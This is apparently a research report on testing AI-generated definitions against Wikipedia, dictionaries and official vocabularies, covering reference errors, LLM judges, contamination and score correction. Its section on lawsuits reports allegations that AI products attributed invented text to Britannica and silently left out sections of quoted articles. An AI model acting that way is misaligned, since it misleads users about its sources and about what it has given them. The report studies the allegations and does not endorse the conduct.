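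Encyclopædia Britannica's *Fatally Flawed* (2006) called on Nature to fully retract its comparison of Britannica and Wikipedia. Nature had sent one reviewer only the 350-word introduction to a 6,000-word article on lipids, then counted material from the rest of the article as missing. The text on the aldol reaction combined passages from two Britannica articles with a linking clause that, according to Britannica, Nature's editors had written. Nature also hadn't verified the reviewers' criticisms. For example, it counted the spelling "Crotone" as an error, although the US Board on Geographic Names prefers it.

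Some of the alleged errors were disagreements about terminology. One reviewer wanted *Homo heidelbergensis* instead of "early *Homo sapiens*", and Britannica replied that specialists disagree about how to classify these fossils. An expert checking a generated definition could likewise mark a defensible term as an error.

Nature (2006) refused to retract the article. It replied that it had used excerpts from both encyclopedias, and that reviewers who did not know the source had no reason to favour either one. It also noted that Britannica had disputed fewer than half of the reviewers' points.

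This reply supports the comparison between the two encyclopedias better than it supports the totals, because mistaken criticisms could have inflated both totals. But if Britannica left more than half of its 123 alleged faults undisputed, it had at least 62 faults in 42 articles. A professionally edited encyclopedia is therefore an imperfect standard too. The information scientist Michael Twidale told Nature that "we have an 18-carat standard, not a 24-carat one".

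Later results vary by field and purpose. One study in Smith's review found Wikipedia's surgical information accurate but incomplete, and another found its drug information too variable for professionals. Most of those that assessed it for medical students found it unsuitable. Smith warns that some studies compared Wikipedia with unsuitable sources and that its articles keep changing.

Kräenbring, Monzon Penza and colleagues (2014), in *Accuracy and Completeness of Drug Information in Wikipedia*, got a much better result for drugs. They collected facts about 100 drugs from two German pharmacology textbooks, kept only the facts that appeared in both, and looked for them in German Wikipedia. They rated its information as 99.7% accurate and 83.8% complete. Lecturers considered only 84 of the 224 missing facts relevant to a basic course.

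The 99.7% figure presumably covers only the textbook facts that Wikipedia included. The paper's formula divides Wikipedia's correct statements by all the facts the textbooks share, and Wikipedia included only 83.8% of those, so the formula could not give a higher result than that. The figure also leaves out everything else in the Wikipedia articles, which may be less reliable than facts on which two textbooks agree.

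The two German textbooks shared only about 55% of their content, and two English-language ones shared 74%. A checker who used one textbook as the standard would therefore find no support for much of the other, even if both were correct.

### Citations

Wikipedia's citations make errors easier to find, but many statements lack adequate support. According to *Multilingual Reference Need Assessment System for Wikipedia* (2026), more than 550,000 articles in the English edition had at least one "citation needed" tag in September 2025. Editors add these tags by hand, so other unsourced statements are probably untagged.

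*How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (2025) examined 1,500 articles about people. About 20% of the claims in the opening sections had no support in the rest of the article. In the body, about 27% of the claims with automatically downloadable sources had no support in those sources. The first figure matters more here because an evaluator would normally look for a definition in the opening section. Both figures may be different for articles about concepts.

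### Contradictions between articles

A checker who finds support in one Wikipedia article may overlook a contradiction in another. Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, built a program that searches Wikipedia for statements that conflict with a given fact. They ran it on 700 random facts from the English edition of 1 November 2024. It flagged 44, and people confirmed that 23 of them contradicted something else in Wikipedia. That is 3.3% of the sample, with a margin of error of 1.7 percentage points at 99% confidence. The true rate may be higher, because the program can miss contradictions.

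In one case, the article on Oscar Niemeyer gave the architect Lúcio Costa's age in 1936 as 29, but Costa's own article gave his birth year as 1902. Semnani and colleagues also compiled 331 contradictory facts from articles on important topics. Just over half involved numbers. In about 35 cases (10.6%), the articles defined or interpreted the same term differently.

The 3.3% is the share of facts that conflict with another statement, not an error rate. When two statements conflict, one is often correct, so the share of facts in these conflicts that are wrong may be lower than 3.3% of the total. But this method would miss an error that Wikipedia repeats consistently.

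Two articles can differ without contradicting each other. For example, one gives the formula of the mineral chrysoberyl as Al₂BeO₄ and another gives it as BeAl₂O₄, and both are valid. Two differently worded definitions can also both be right.

Contradictions within Wikipedia also affect the tests that researchers build from it. Semnani and colleagues examined FEVEROUS, a collection of claims for testing automatic fact-checkers, and found that 7.3% of the claims labeled as supported by Wikipedia were contradicted elsewhere in Wikipedia. The correct label for these claims depends on which article the fact-checker reads.

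An automated judge may not report a conflict between two Wikipedia passages even when it sees both. In *WikiContradict*, Hou, Pascale and colleagues (2024) collected contradictions that Wikipedia's editors had tagged, such as whether two or three monks know the recipe for Chartreuse liqueur. They gave five models pairs of contradictory passages and asked 48 questions about them. The models reported both answers and the conflict between them in only 2% to 10% of cases. Usually, they gave only one answer or favoured one over the other.

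Warning the models about possible contradictions raised the best score from 10.4% to 43.8%, mainly by improving answers where the contradiction was obvious. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may do better. Sun and colleagues later reused the questions in multiple-choice form, because a judge's beliefs could bias its grading of free-text answers.

### Missing articles and missing facts

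A correct definition can score badly if it includes facts that Wikipedia leaves out. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) checked claims from generated biographies against the web and against the person's article in a 2023 copy of English Wikipedia. The Wikipedia articles supported only two-fifths of the claims that the web supported. For methods that produced long answers, the share of supported claims was about 20 percentage points lower when checked against Wikipedia than against the web.

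Some of the missing facts may have been in other Wikipedia articles, since the test used only the article about the person. Web pages can also be wrong, so support on the web does not prove a claim is true. But with a gap this large, a low score against Wikipedia can reflect omissions in the article as much as errors by the model.

The problem is probably worse in smaller editions. Kräenbring and colleagues found that German Wikipedia had no separate article for five of their 100 drugs, while English Wikipedia lacked only one. The English edition's information was also more complete (93.1%), though that figure comes from a comparison with different textbooks and covers only 50 drugs. The regional Indonesian words that Muridan tested are even less likely to have useful articles.

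Smaller editions may also offer fewer signs of quality. Editors of English Wikipedia grade articles on a common scale, from "stub" to "featured article". According to *Closing the computational biology ‘knowledge gap’*, Spanish Wikipedia has no site-wide scale, although groups of editors can set their own. An evaluator who wants only well-reviewed articles would therefore need a different method for each language.

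### How the score changes with the standard

In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) show how much the choice of reference can matter. They had language models write an encyclopedia from memory, starting with an article on the American engineer Vannevar Bush and taking further subjects from the links in each article. GPT-5-mini wrote about a million articles, and Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3 wrote about 120,000 each.

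OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano then extracted up to ten claims from each article in a sample and checked them against the subject's Wikipedia article. In a second test, it used up to three pages from other websites that the researchers considered reputable, such as Britannica and government sites. They excluded Wikipedia and its copies.

The table shows the results for 1,000 randomly chosen articles from GPT-5-mini. Each percentage is an average over the articles for which the researchers found evidence.

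| Subjects | Evidence | Articles checked | Supported | Contradicted | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | Wikipedia | 567 | 68.4% | 1.2% | 30.5% |
| All 1,000 | Other websites | 779 | 56.5% | 0.7% | 42.8% |
| The 433 not on Wikipedia | Other websites | 311 | 57.6% | 0.6% | 41.8% |

Adding obscure subjects does not seem to explain the lower score against other websites. If the 779 articles include the 311 in the last row, the other 468, whose subjects are on Wikipedia, averaged about 56% against the other websites. That is about 12 points lower than the score against Wikipedia, although the two sets of articles are not quite the same.

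This is the opposite of the result for biographies, where the web supported more claims than Wikipedia did. The search method may explain the difference. Saeed and Razniewski searched only for the subject's name and read at most three pages, which could easily miss a particular fact. The web is therefore not a single standard either, since the result can depend on how it is searched.

How unsupported claims are counted matters even more. Saeed and Razniewski also report precision, the share of supported claims among those that the evidence either supports or contradicts. On the same set of articles, GPT-5-mini scored 97.1% against Wikipedia by this measure, rather than 68.4%, and the score would be about 39% if each of the 433 subjects without a Wikipedia article counted as a complete failure.

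Saeed and Razniewski also sampled subjects by their distance from the first article, measured in links.

| Links from the first article | Subjects on Wikipedia | Supported | Contradicted | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 of 10 | 94.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| 2 | 184 of 200 | 84.6% | 1.1% | 14.4% |
| 3 | 168 of 200 | 80.3% | 0.6% | 19.1% |
| 4 | 134 of 200 | 72.6% | 1.4% | 26.0% |
| 5 | 111 of 200 | 69.0% | 1.2% | 29.8% |
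| 6 | 102 of 200 | 56.0% | 1.0% | 43.0% |

*LLMPEDIA* (2026), a later paper about the project's website, reports that the whole audit covered 20,092 claims about 2,010 subjects. It concludes from the low rate of contradictions that the model does not make more false claims about distant subjects. The figures do not establish this, because an invented detail about an obscure subject would probably be missing from the evidence rather than contradicted by it. At a distance of six links, the share of true claims could be anywhere from 56% to 99%, even if the judge made no mistakes.

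The judge made some errors. One person checked 99 of its verdicts based on Wikipedia, including 33 of "refuted", the paper's word for contradicted. The paper reports that the person agreed with 81.8% of these 33 verdicts, or 27, but also that the person labeled only 24 claims "refuted" in all. These figures can't both be right, so the low contradiction rates are less certain than they look.

The choice of subjects also changed the scores. On subjects that all three models had written about, Wikipedia supported 88.6% of GPT-5-mini's claims, 85.8% of DeepSeek's and 79.1% of Llama's. On samples from each model's own list, the figures fell to 78.6%, 77.6% and 64.5%.

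Wikipedia's coverage of the topic probably matters too. It had articles on 83.0% of DeepSeek's subjects related to the US civil rights movement, but only 70.3% of those related to Dutch colonisation in Southeast Asia. Even among subjects with articles, a larger share of claims was unsupported for Dutch colonisation (24.8%) than for the civil rights movement (17.4%).

Finally, Saeed and Razniewski compared GPT-5-mini's articles with those in Grokipedia, an AI-written encyclopedia from Elon Musk's company xAI. They chose 1,000 of the most heavily edited Wikipedia subjects that Grokipedia also covered, and collected the Grokipedia articles in February 2026.

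| Encyclopedia | Evidence | Supported | Contradicted | Unsupported | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMpedia | Wikipedia | 86.0% | 0.8% | 13.3% | 98.6% |
| Grokipedia | Wikipedia | 79.1% | 1.8% | 19.1% | 97.3% |
| LLMpedia | Other websites | 76.3% | 0.7% | 23.0% | 98.8% |
| Grokipedia | Other websites | 73.4% | 1.7% | 24.9% | 97.0% |

LLMpedia came first by both standards, but its lead in supported claims shrank from 6.9 points to 2.9. Because scores varied widely between articles, the smaller lead is only about twice its standard error, and chance could explain some of it. The comparison may also be unfair to Grokipedia, whose articles averaged 7,376 words versus LLMpedia's 2,016. Longer articles probably contain more minor details, which are harder to find in any reference.

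Grokipedia's wording was much closer to Wikipedia's than LLMpedia's was. Grokipedia scored 0.493 and LLMpedia 0.256 on a 0-to-1 measure of shared vocabulary that gives rare words more weight. Yet Wikipedia supported fewer of Grokipedia's claims, which is further evidence that resemblance to a reference is a poor test of accuracy.

### Encyclopedia articles as definitions

Wikipedia's policy is that it is not a dictionary. Its articles are about things, people and ideas, so most verbs and adjectives have no article. Editors may delete or merge an article that can never be more than a definition. Some words are therefore missing on purpose, and their absence is not evidence that a model invented them.

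A Wikipedia article should normally begin by defining or describing its subject, but its first sentence does not have to say what kind of thing the subject is and how it differs from others of that kind. In recent years, the English article on solar eclipses has opened by explaining when an eclipse occurs, without calling it an "event" or anything similar. Readers can easily follow this, but a program that compares the form of two definitions might have trouble. An article with a purely descriptive title, such as a list or a history, may not open with a definition at all.

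An evaluator could use the whole article instead. This avoids treating an introduction as the complete article, as Britannica accused Nature of doing with lipids. But a long article contains many facts that a definition does not need, and an evaluator who expects them all would penalise a good short definition. The article is more useful for checking whether a definition's claims are true than for deciding what the definition should include.

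Wikipedia's editorial rules can also cause omissions. Kräenbring and colleagues note that its style guide for drug articles discourages detailed information on doses. A correct dose in a model's definition might therefore have no support in Wikipedia.

### Changing articles

A single edit to a Wikipedia article can reverse the definition it gives, so the same AI-generated definition can pass when checked against one version and fail against another. Most edits probably leave the definition unchanged, but the German drug articles that Kräenbring and colleagues studied averaged 263 edits each, and the one on methylphenidate, a drug for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, had 1,418.

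Frequent editing can also remove errors. Both encyclopedias corrected some of their articles after Nature's comparison. Semnani and colleagues found that editors had since resolved many of the contradictions tagged in the WikiContradict data. A test that still uses the old passages could therefore penalise a model for giving the corrected answer.

Wikipedia keeps almost all past versions of its articles, so evaluators can make a test repeatable by using a dated copy. Semnani and colleagues used one from November 2024. But a fixed copy becomes outdated. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* appeared in October 2026 and used a copy from 2023, which would have contained no support for claims about later events.

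### Memory of the reference text

Developers routinely train language models on Wikipedia, so a model can score higher because it has memorised the text. Researchers call this contamination, and it can also happen with dictionary entries.

This effect is difficult to measure. Hou and colleagues asked models the WikiContradict questions without showing them the passages. Mistral 7B's answers fully or partly matched Wikipedia in 37.5% of cases, and GPT-4's did in 60.4%. The researchers interpret this as a significant overlap between the models' knowledge and Wikipedia. But more than half of the questions in the full set were yes-or-no questions with contradictory answers. If one passage implied "yes" and the other "no", any definite reply would have matched Wikipedia at least partly.

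More seriously, a model can learn Wikipedia's mistakes. If the model that writes a definition and the automated judge both learned the same false statement from Wikipedia, and the evaluator uses the article as the reference, all three will agree. Their agreement isn't further evidence that the statement is true, because all three rely on Wikipedia. Hou and colleagues point out that developers usually remove editors' warning tags when they prepare Wikipedia for training, so a model may learn a disputed statement without the warning.

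One remedy is to test models on text too recent to be in their training data. *Wiki Live Challenge* (2026) uses Wikipedia articles from after the training cut-offs of the main current models. It also checks generated statements against the sources they cite, which gives a second standard besides Wikipedia. However, new articles are mostly about new subjects, so this approach is less useful for testing definitions of established words. Editors have also had less time to correct new articles.

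### AI-written text and circular sources

Language models may also have written parts of recent articles. If a model's invented definition enters Wikipedia, an evaluator could later use it to mark the same invention as correct.

Editors of the English edition have responded with stricter rules. In August 2025, they began allowing pages with clear signs of unreviewed AI text to be deleted without the usual week of discussion. In March 2026, they banned using language models to write or rewrite articles, with narrow exceptions such as basic copy-editing. Other language editions set their own rules.

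Such rules should reduce the problem, but editors still have to notice AI-written text. They can easily recognise an invented source or a leftover chatbot reply, but may miss one wrong detail in a fluent definition. An evaluator can avoid most AI-written text by using a copy of Wikipedia from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but that copy will lack newer terms.

People can create circular evidence without AI. In 2008, an American student added a joke to the Wikipedia article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon, saying the animal was also called the "Brazilian aardvark". Newspapers and a book repeated the name, and Wikipedia then cited a newspaper as its source. A checker who consulted both Wikipedia and the newspaper would have found two sources that both traced back to the joke. The case is especially awkward for definitions because enough people repeated the name for it to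 gain some real use.

Checking a claim against a source other than Wikipedia is therefore a safeguard only if that source didn't take the claim from Wikipedia. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* found that nearly all the claims supported by Wikipedia were also supported on the web, but some of those web pages may have taken their facts from Wikipedia. Saeed and Razniewski excluded Wikipedia and its copies, which removes the most obvious repetition but not newspaper articles whose writers relied on Wikipedia. For an important claim, a checker can use the Wikipedia article's history to see whether the claim appeared there before it appeared in the other source.

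## What are the limits of dictionaries and official vocabularies as standards?

Dictionaries define the verbs and adjectives that Wikipedia leaves out, and trained editors base the entries on large collections of real usage. A generated definition that conflicts with several good dictionaries is probably wrong. But dictionaries differ in how they divide words into senses, add new words late, and describe some things too loosely to identify them. Official vocabularies are more exact, but only within their own fields.

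### From evidence to entry

Lexicographers, the people who write dictionaries, usually start with a corpus, a searchable collection of texts. A program lists sentences that contain the word being defined, and the lexicographer groups those that seem to share a meaning. The lexicographer then sets aside uses that are too rare to record and writes a definition for each remaining group.

Evidence of how a word is used rarely determines how many senses it should be divided into. Adam Kilgarriff, who worked on both dictionaries and language technology, argued in *I Don't Believe in Word Senses* (1997) that people group a word's uses for a purpose, and that a different purpose can justify different groups. A historical dictionary keeps obsolete senses that would only confuse a learner. According to *Towards Automated Lexicography*, English learner's dictionaries also try to limit their definitions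 to a vocabulary of about 3,500 words, which favours broad, simple descriptions.

The same paper compares two learner's dictionaries on "money". The Cambridge Learner's Dictionary has one definition, which covers coins and banknotes "that are used to buy things". The Oxford Advanced Learner's Dictionary has several, including one that describes money as something people get from work or sales and then spend, and another that describes it as cash. Read strictly, Cambridge's definition leaves out money in a bank account, and Oxford's first one leaves out inherited money. Few readers would misunderstand the word because of either gap.

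The difference still affects scores. Suppose one model defines "money" only as coins and notes, while another gives two senses, "what people earn and spend" and "coins and notes". The table shows how a strict judge would score them against Cambridge's one definition and Oxford's two. A model loses precision for adding a sense the dictionary lacks and recall for leaving out one it lists.

| Generated entry | Against Cambridge | Against Oxford |
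|---|---|---|
| One sense | Precision 100%, recall 100% | Precision 100%, recall 50% |
| Two senses | Precision 50%, recall 100% | Precision 100%, recall 100% |

Each entry is perfect by one standard but half wrong or half complete by the other. A more lenient judge could decide that Cambridge's definition also covers what people earn and spend, and give the second entry full marks. Evaluators can avoid the problem by testing only words with a single sense, but that would exclude many words. In the Japanese data behind *Towards Automated Lexicography*, 40% of the headwords had more than one sense.

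### How often annotators disagree

Researchers have measured how clearly dictionaries separate a word's senses by asking people to choose the sense that fits the word in a text. In *The English All-Words Task* (2004), Snyder and Palmer reported that annotators using WordNet's senses made the same choice about 72.5% of the time. In *Making Fine-Grained and Coarse-Grained Sense Distinctions* (2007), Palmer, Dang and Fellbaum found 71% agreement on verbs. Agreement rose to 82% when they merged closely related senses, although fewer options also make chance agreement more likely.

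WordNet is a hard test because it often divides senses very finely. *OntoNotes* (2006), a large collection of annotated text, uses broader senses that were revised until annotators agreed about 90% of the time.

These figures concern words in sentences, so they do not show how often people would disagree about whether a definition is correct. But they are a reason to be cautious about errors of sense. If a judge marks a definition wrong for matching sense 3 instead of sense 4, another trained person might well have put the same use under sense 3.

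### What an entry can establish

Even if lexicographers agreed on every sense, their entries would still be reports of how people use words. The American philosopher W. V. Quine made this point in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), while examining the idea that some sentences, such as "No bachelor is married", are true purely because of what their words mean. He argued that a dictionary's definition of "bachelor" as "unmarried man" cannot explain why such sentences are true, because a lexicographer is "an empirical scientist, whose business is the recording of antecedent facts". Lexicographers write that definition because they believe people already use the two expressions alike, so the entry does not give them the same meaning.

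Quine allowed an exception for new notation that someone introduces explicitly as an abbreviation. Definitions in contracts and technical standards are similar, because their authors do set the meaning.

One objection to Quine's account is that dictionaries also influence usage. People look words up to settle arguments and then follow the entry, so a definition can help create the usage it reports. Quine's point still holds, because an entry that nobody followed would not change usage, but dictionaries and usage are not fully independent.

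Grice and Strawson's *In Defense of a Dogma* (1956) objects to Quine's larger conclusion, that no clear line separates truths about meaning from truths about the world. It compares the claim that a three-year-old understands Russell's theory of types, an advanced piece of logic, with the claim that a three-year-old is an adult. We would find the first hard to believe, but we would suspect that someone who made the second did not understand the word "adult". If Grice and Strawson are right, a checker can often distinguish a mistake about a word from a mistake about the thing it describes.

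Hilary Putnam found a different gap between usage and meaning. In *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), he said he could not tell an elm from a beech and knew much the same about each. Yet when he said "elm" he referred to elms, because other people in his community could tell the trees apart. Putnam called this the division of linguistic labour. He thought the world also helps to fix what a word refers to. Ancient Greeks might have had no way to distinguish gold from some similar metal, but on Putnam's view that metal was not gold even then, because its underlying nature was different.

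A dictionary entry can match what most people know about a word and still fail to identify the thing. "A large deciduous tree" is roughly what many speakers could say about an elm, but it fits a beech equally well. Dictionaries often deal with this by adding a botanical name for a tree or the atomic number 79 for gold. Such entries rely on botanists or chemists as well as on ordinary usage.

The psychologist Barbara Malt challenged the idea that a thing's hidden structure determines what people call it. In *Water Is Not H2O* (1994), she asked people to estimate how much H2O various liquids contained. They estimated that tea, which they did not call water, contained more H2O than some liquids they did call water, such as swamp water. A liquid's source and use seem to affect what people call it, as well as its chemistry. So a chemist's definition is the right standard for a question about the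 compound, but an imperfect guide to what people mean by "water" in a kitchen.

### Official vocabularies

An official body can avoid some of these problems by deciding what a term will mean. In 2006, the International Astronomical Union (IAU) defined a planet as a body that orbits the Sun, has enough mass for gravity to make it nearly round, and has cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit. Pluto fails the last condition, so a generated definition that includes Pluto conflicts with the IAU's.

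The IAU wrote its definition of "planet" for our solar system. Used as a general definition, it would exclude the bodies orbiting other stars that astronomers also call planets. An evaluator who used it that way would mark correct definitions as wrong.

Official terms can also conflict with everyday ones. To a botanist, a tomato is a fruit and a banana is a berry. In *Nix v. Hedden* (1893), the US Supreme Court ruled that tomatoes were vegetables under a tariff law because people bought and ate them as vegetables. Even readers who know the field may find an official definition odd. Most of the automated judges that Ejaz and colleagues tested rejected most of the ISO's definitions.

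Official definitions can go out of date on a specific day. Until 20 May 2019, the kilogram was defined as the mass of a metal cylinder kept near Paris. It is now defined by a fixed value of the Planck constant, a number from quantum physics. In 2023, medical societies renamed non-alcoholic fatty liver disease and changed its diagnostic criteria, so replacing the old name does not fully update an old definition. A model trained on both older and newer texts can give the outdated definition, and a checker with an old copy of the vocabulary would accept it.

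### Contested and new terms

For some words, choosing a reference entry means taking a side in a dispute. In July 2022, official figures showed that US economic output had fallen for a second quarter in a row, which is a common definition of a recession. The committee of economists that dates American recessions uses a broader test that includes employment and income, and it did not declare one. The definition was then the subject of a political argument, and an evaluator who accepted only one of the two would have marked the other as wrong.

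The philosopher W. B. Gallie argued in *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956) that using some concepts, such as democracy and art, involves disputing what they mean. Dictionary editors cannot always stay out of such disputes. In 2020, Merriam-Webster agreed to revise its entry for "racism" after Kennedy Mitchum, a recent graduate, complained that people quoted it to argue that racism was only personal prejudice. The editors replied that the entry already covered systemic racism but could do so more clearly. For such words, it may be better for an answer to report the competing definitions than to match any single entry.

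Dictionaries may have no entry for a new word, because editors normally wait for evidence that it has spread and will last. Cambridge added "delulu", one of the slang words in the experiment by Rudinger and colleagues, to its online dictionary in August 2025, after it had been common on social media for some time. A missing entry is therefore weak evidence that a model has invented a word.

A dictionary entry is not quite proof that a word is real, either. A 1934 Merriam-Webster dictionary defined "dord" as "density" because someone had misread a note that "D or d" was an abbreviation for density. The word stayed in print until 1947. Editors at the New Oxford American Dictionary later made up "esquivalience" and defined it as the avoidance of one's duties, to catch anyone who copied their work. A checker who relied on either dictionary would have accepted an invented definition.

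### Lawsuits over copied and invented text

Several lawsuits now concern copying, and publishers' terms also limit who can use their work as a standard. Encyclopædia Britannica and Merriam-Webster's *Britannica v. Perplexity Complaint* (2025) quotes Britannica's terms of use, which forbid automated data gathering for AI training or "computer analysis" without written consent. Researchers who need thousands of definitions therefore have a reason to use free sources such as Wiktionary, but these have gaps too. *Towards Automated Lexicography* notes that Wiktionary's entry for the Japanese verb *mukiau*, "to face", lacked the sense of tackling a problem.

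Britannica and its subsidiary Merriam-Webster sued Perplexity in September 2025 and OpenAI in March 2026, both in federal court in New York. They allege that each company's product, when asked how Merriam-Webster defines "plagiarize", gave the dictionary's exact definition. Entangled Text's *Encyclopaedia Britannica sues Anthropic, saying Claude repeats its articles* (2026), a news item from a seller of writing software, reports that Britannica also sued Anthropic in Delaware on 4 December 2026, citing nearly word-for-word output from two Claude models.

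If the allegation about "plagiarize" is true, the products answered the question correctly, since the user had asked for the dictionary's own definition.

The publishers also accuse Perplexity and OpenAI of attributing invented text to them, which they say violates trademark law. According to the law firm Reed Smith, this claim does not require proof of copying and could apply even if the training was lawful. The claim also covers undisclosed omissions. In one example from the complaint against Perplexity, a user asked for exact passages from Britannica's article on physics. Perplexity reproduced the sections on quantum mechanics and fundamental forces but left out two sections between them without telling the user.

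A model can define a word correctly but falsely attribute the definition to Merriam-Webster. To detect this error, the checker has to read Merriam-Webster's own entry, since another dictionary can only show whether the definition is correct.

In November 2025, Perplexity asked the court to dismiss the copyright claim over its outputs. It blamed "atypical usage" by people, probably the plaintiffs themselves, who had explicitly asked for verbatim copies, as quoted in MLex's *Perplexity urges dismissal of Britannica, Webster's 'output' infringement claim* (2025). It argued that users are legally responsible for such copying, according to Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity Asks Judge to Ax User Infringement Claim in AI Suit* (2025). The publishers replied that Perplexity should not be able to shift liability to its users.

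OpenAI replied publicly that its models "are trained on publicly available data and grounded in fair use", as quoted in Courthouse News' *Reference giants launch copyright fight against OpenAI*. Fair use is a defence to copyright claims, so the reply does not address the accusation about invented text.

The main questions appear to remain open. Law360's page tracking the Perplexity case, *Encyclopaedia Britannica, Inc. et al v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2025), lists no ruling, though its latest entry is from November 2025. AI Law Wiki's *Encyclopaedia Britannica v OpenAI 2026* (2026) reported no rulings in the OpenAI case as of April 2026. The Anthropic case has just begun. According to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026), other publishers were still waiting in November 2026 for a fair use ruling in their own case against OpenAI.

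Courts have let similar claims about false attribution go ahead. Barry Sookman (2025) describes a December 2025 decision in the publisher Ziff Davis's case against OpenAI. The judge accepted that using a famous trademark in generated text that the owner did not write could support a claim. Loeb & Loeb (2025) report that a court also refused to dismiss a claim against the AI company Cohere, whose model allegedly made up articles and attached publishers' names to them. Judges assume that the allegations are true when deciding whether to dismiss a claim, so neither decision establishes how often such errors happen.

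### Ordinary meaning in court

American judges often consult dictionaries when a case depends on the ordinary meaning of a word, but dictionaries can support both sides. In *Muscarello v. United States* (1998), the Supreme Court had to decide whether someone who keeps a gun in a vehicle "carries" it. The five justices in the majority cited general dictionaries in which "carry" includes transporting something in a vehicle. The four dissenters cited a law dictionary that defined carrying a weapon as having it on one's person.

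In 2024, Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, suggested that courts could consult language models as well as dictionaries. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance*, the question was whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping". Newsom found the dictionaries inconclusive and asked ChatGPT and Google's Bard, and both answered that it did. The court decided the case on other grounds. In a later case, *United States v. Deleon*, he asked three models about the phrase "physically restrained" ten times each and got answers that varied in wording but broadly agreed.

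Newsom argued that models learn from a huge amount of everyday writing and can interpret whole phrases, which dictionaries often do not define. But in *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025), the law professor Jonathan Choi found that models' answers to legal interpretation questions depended heavily on the wording of the prompt and the choice of model. Even when answers are consistent, they can be wrong. A model's answer is also not a survey of ordinary use, because developers train models on dictionaries and legal texts too and then adjust how they respond.

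A judge who wants evidence of how a word is used can search a corpus instead of a dictionary and read the sentences that contain the word. Both sides can then check the same examples, although someone still has to decide which examples use the word in the same sense.

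## How should a test of definitions be designed and reported?

The score in a test of definitions depends on the model, the terms, the references and the judge, so a useful report describes all four and estimates how often the judge was wrong. Expert time is usually the main cost, so a good design uses experts only where a program or a reference entry is not enough.

### Choosing the terms

The sample should include common, rare and new terms from several fields, because a model can do well on one group and badly on another. Word counts in a large collection of text, such as the one Jung and Gonen searched, give a repeatable measure of rarity. With 100 terms in a group, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points if the model defines 90% of them correctly and 10 points if it defines half correctly. Three levels of rarity in four fields would make 12 groups, or 1,200 terms. Asking for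 each definition three times, to catch answers that vary, would triple the number of answers to judge.

An overall score should weight each group of words by how often people ask about it. Suppose a model defines 98% of common words and 70% of rare ones correctly. If half the words in the test are rare, the model scores 84%. But if only 5% of real requests are about rare words, users get a correct definition 96.6% of the time. Researchers who don't know how often people ask about each group should report a separate score for each.

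Experts should help choose the terms, although this takes some of their time before the test has produced any results. In a case study with 64 questions about medicine and elections, Norman and colleagues wrote the medical questions themselves and had a physician supply the diagnoses. They concluded that the results lack validity when experts join late.

Norman and colleagues also want tests to be open, so that other researchers can repeat them. But published terms can end up in a model's training data. One compromise is to publish the method and the terms from past rounds, then draw new terms for each round.

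One group of terms should be invented, to test whether a model abstains when it should. A program can generate thousands of them quickly, but someone has to search for each one again before reusing it. The report should score these terms separately, because the researcher decides how many to include. It should also give the abstention rate for real terms, because otherwise a model that refuses most requests will look knowledgeable.

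### Fixing the references and the categories

The report should give the edition and date of each reference, and the researchers should keep a copy of each if the licence allows it.

A second reference can expose errors in the first if neither took its text from the other. When the two conflict, an expert should decide. If they conflict on 5% of 1,200 terms, for example, the expert has 60 cases to settle. The expert should also check a few entries on which the references agree, since both can be wrong.

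A test report should count contradicted, unsupported and incomplete definitions separately instead of grouping them all as "wrong", although sorting them takes longer. Belikova and Rykov (2026) point out in *Mycelium*, a review of tests for detecting hallucinations, that a yes-or-no label makes a contradiction look the same as an unsupported addition.

A report should also count abstentions separately. If a model abstains on 100 of 1,000 real terms and defines 810 correctly, 90% of the definitions it gives are correct, but it has correctly defined only 81% of the terms. Reporting only the first figure would reward the model for skipping hard terms.

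### Planting errors to measure the judge

Researchers can measure how often the judge is wrong by giving it some definitions they know are correct and others in which they have planted errors. The judge's acceptance rate, *A*, is the share of correct definitions that it accepts, and its detection rate, *D*, is the share of definitions with planted errors that it rejects.

Planting errors takes much less work than finding natural ones, which *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) describes as infrequent, unpredictable and costly to label. If 5% of a model's definitions are wrong, an expert has to read about 2,000 to find 100 errors. A program can plant 100 in seconds, though a person still has to check that each altered definition is wrong.

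The planted errors should include every type that matters, such as a missing condition, confusion with a related term, or the wrong sense of a word. A judge may detect one type well and another poorly. In *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026), judges found most of the false findings that researchers had added to radiology reports, but undercounted missing findings when a report had more than one.

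The judge should also have the same evidence in this check as in the main test. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) used paired correct and faulty cases with eight types of clinical error. Judges needed the actual responses from the patient record system to detect errors that might not be visible in the final answers.

### Correcting the score

Let *p* be the true share of definitions that are correct and *q* the share that the judge accepts. The judge accepts a share *A* of the correct definitions and a share 1 − *D* of the wrong ones, so

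*q* = *pA* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *D*)

Collecting the terms in *p* gives

*q* = *p*(*A* + *D* − 1) + 1 − *D*

and therefore

*p* = (*q* + *D* − 1) / (*A* + *D* − 1)

This correction comes from medicine. Rogan and Gladen (1978) showed in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who have the disease, and they worked out how to adjust it.

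The example below applies it to 1,000 definitions, of which 900 are correct (*p* = 0.90). The example uses the rates that Ejaz and colleagues measured for two closed-book judges of software definitions.

| | GPT-5.2, reasoning | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate, *A* | 0.332 | 0.746 |
| Detection rate, *D* | 0.961 | 0.630 |
| Correct definitions accepted | 299 | 671 |
| Wrong definitions accepted | 4 | 37 |
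| Share accepted, *q* | 30.3% | 70.8% |
| Wrong definitions among those accepted | 1.3% | 5.2% |
| Corrected share, *p* | 90% | 90% |

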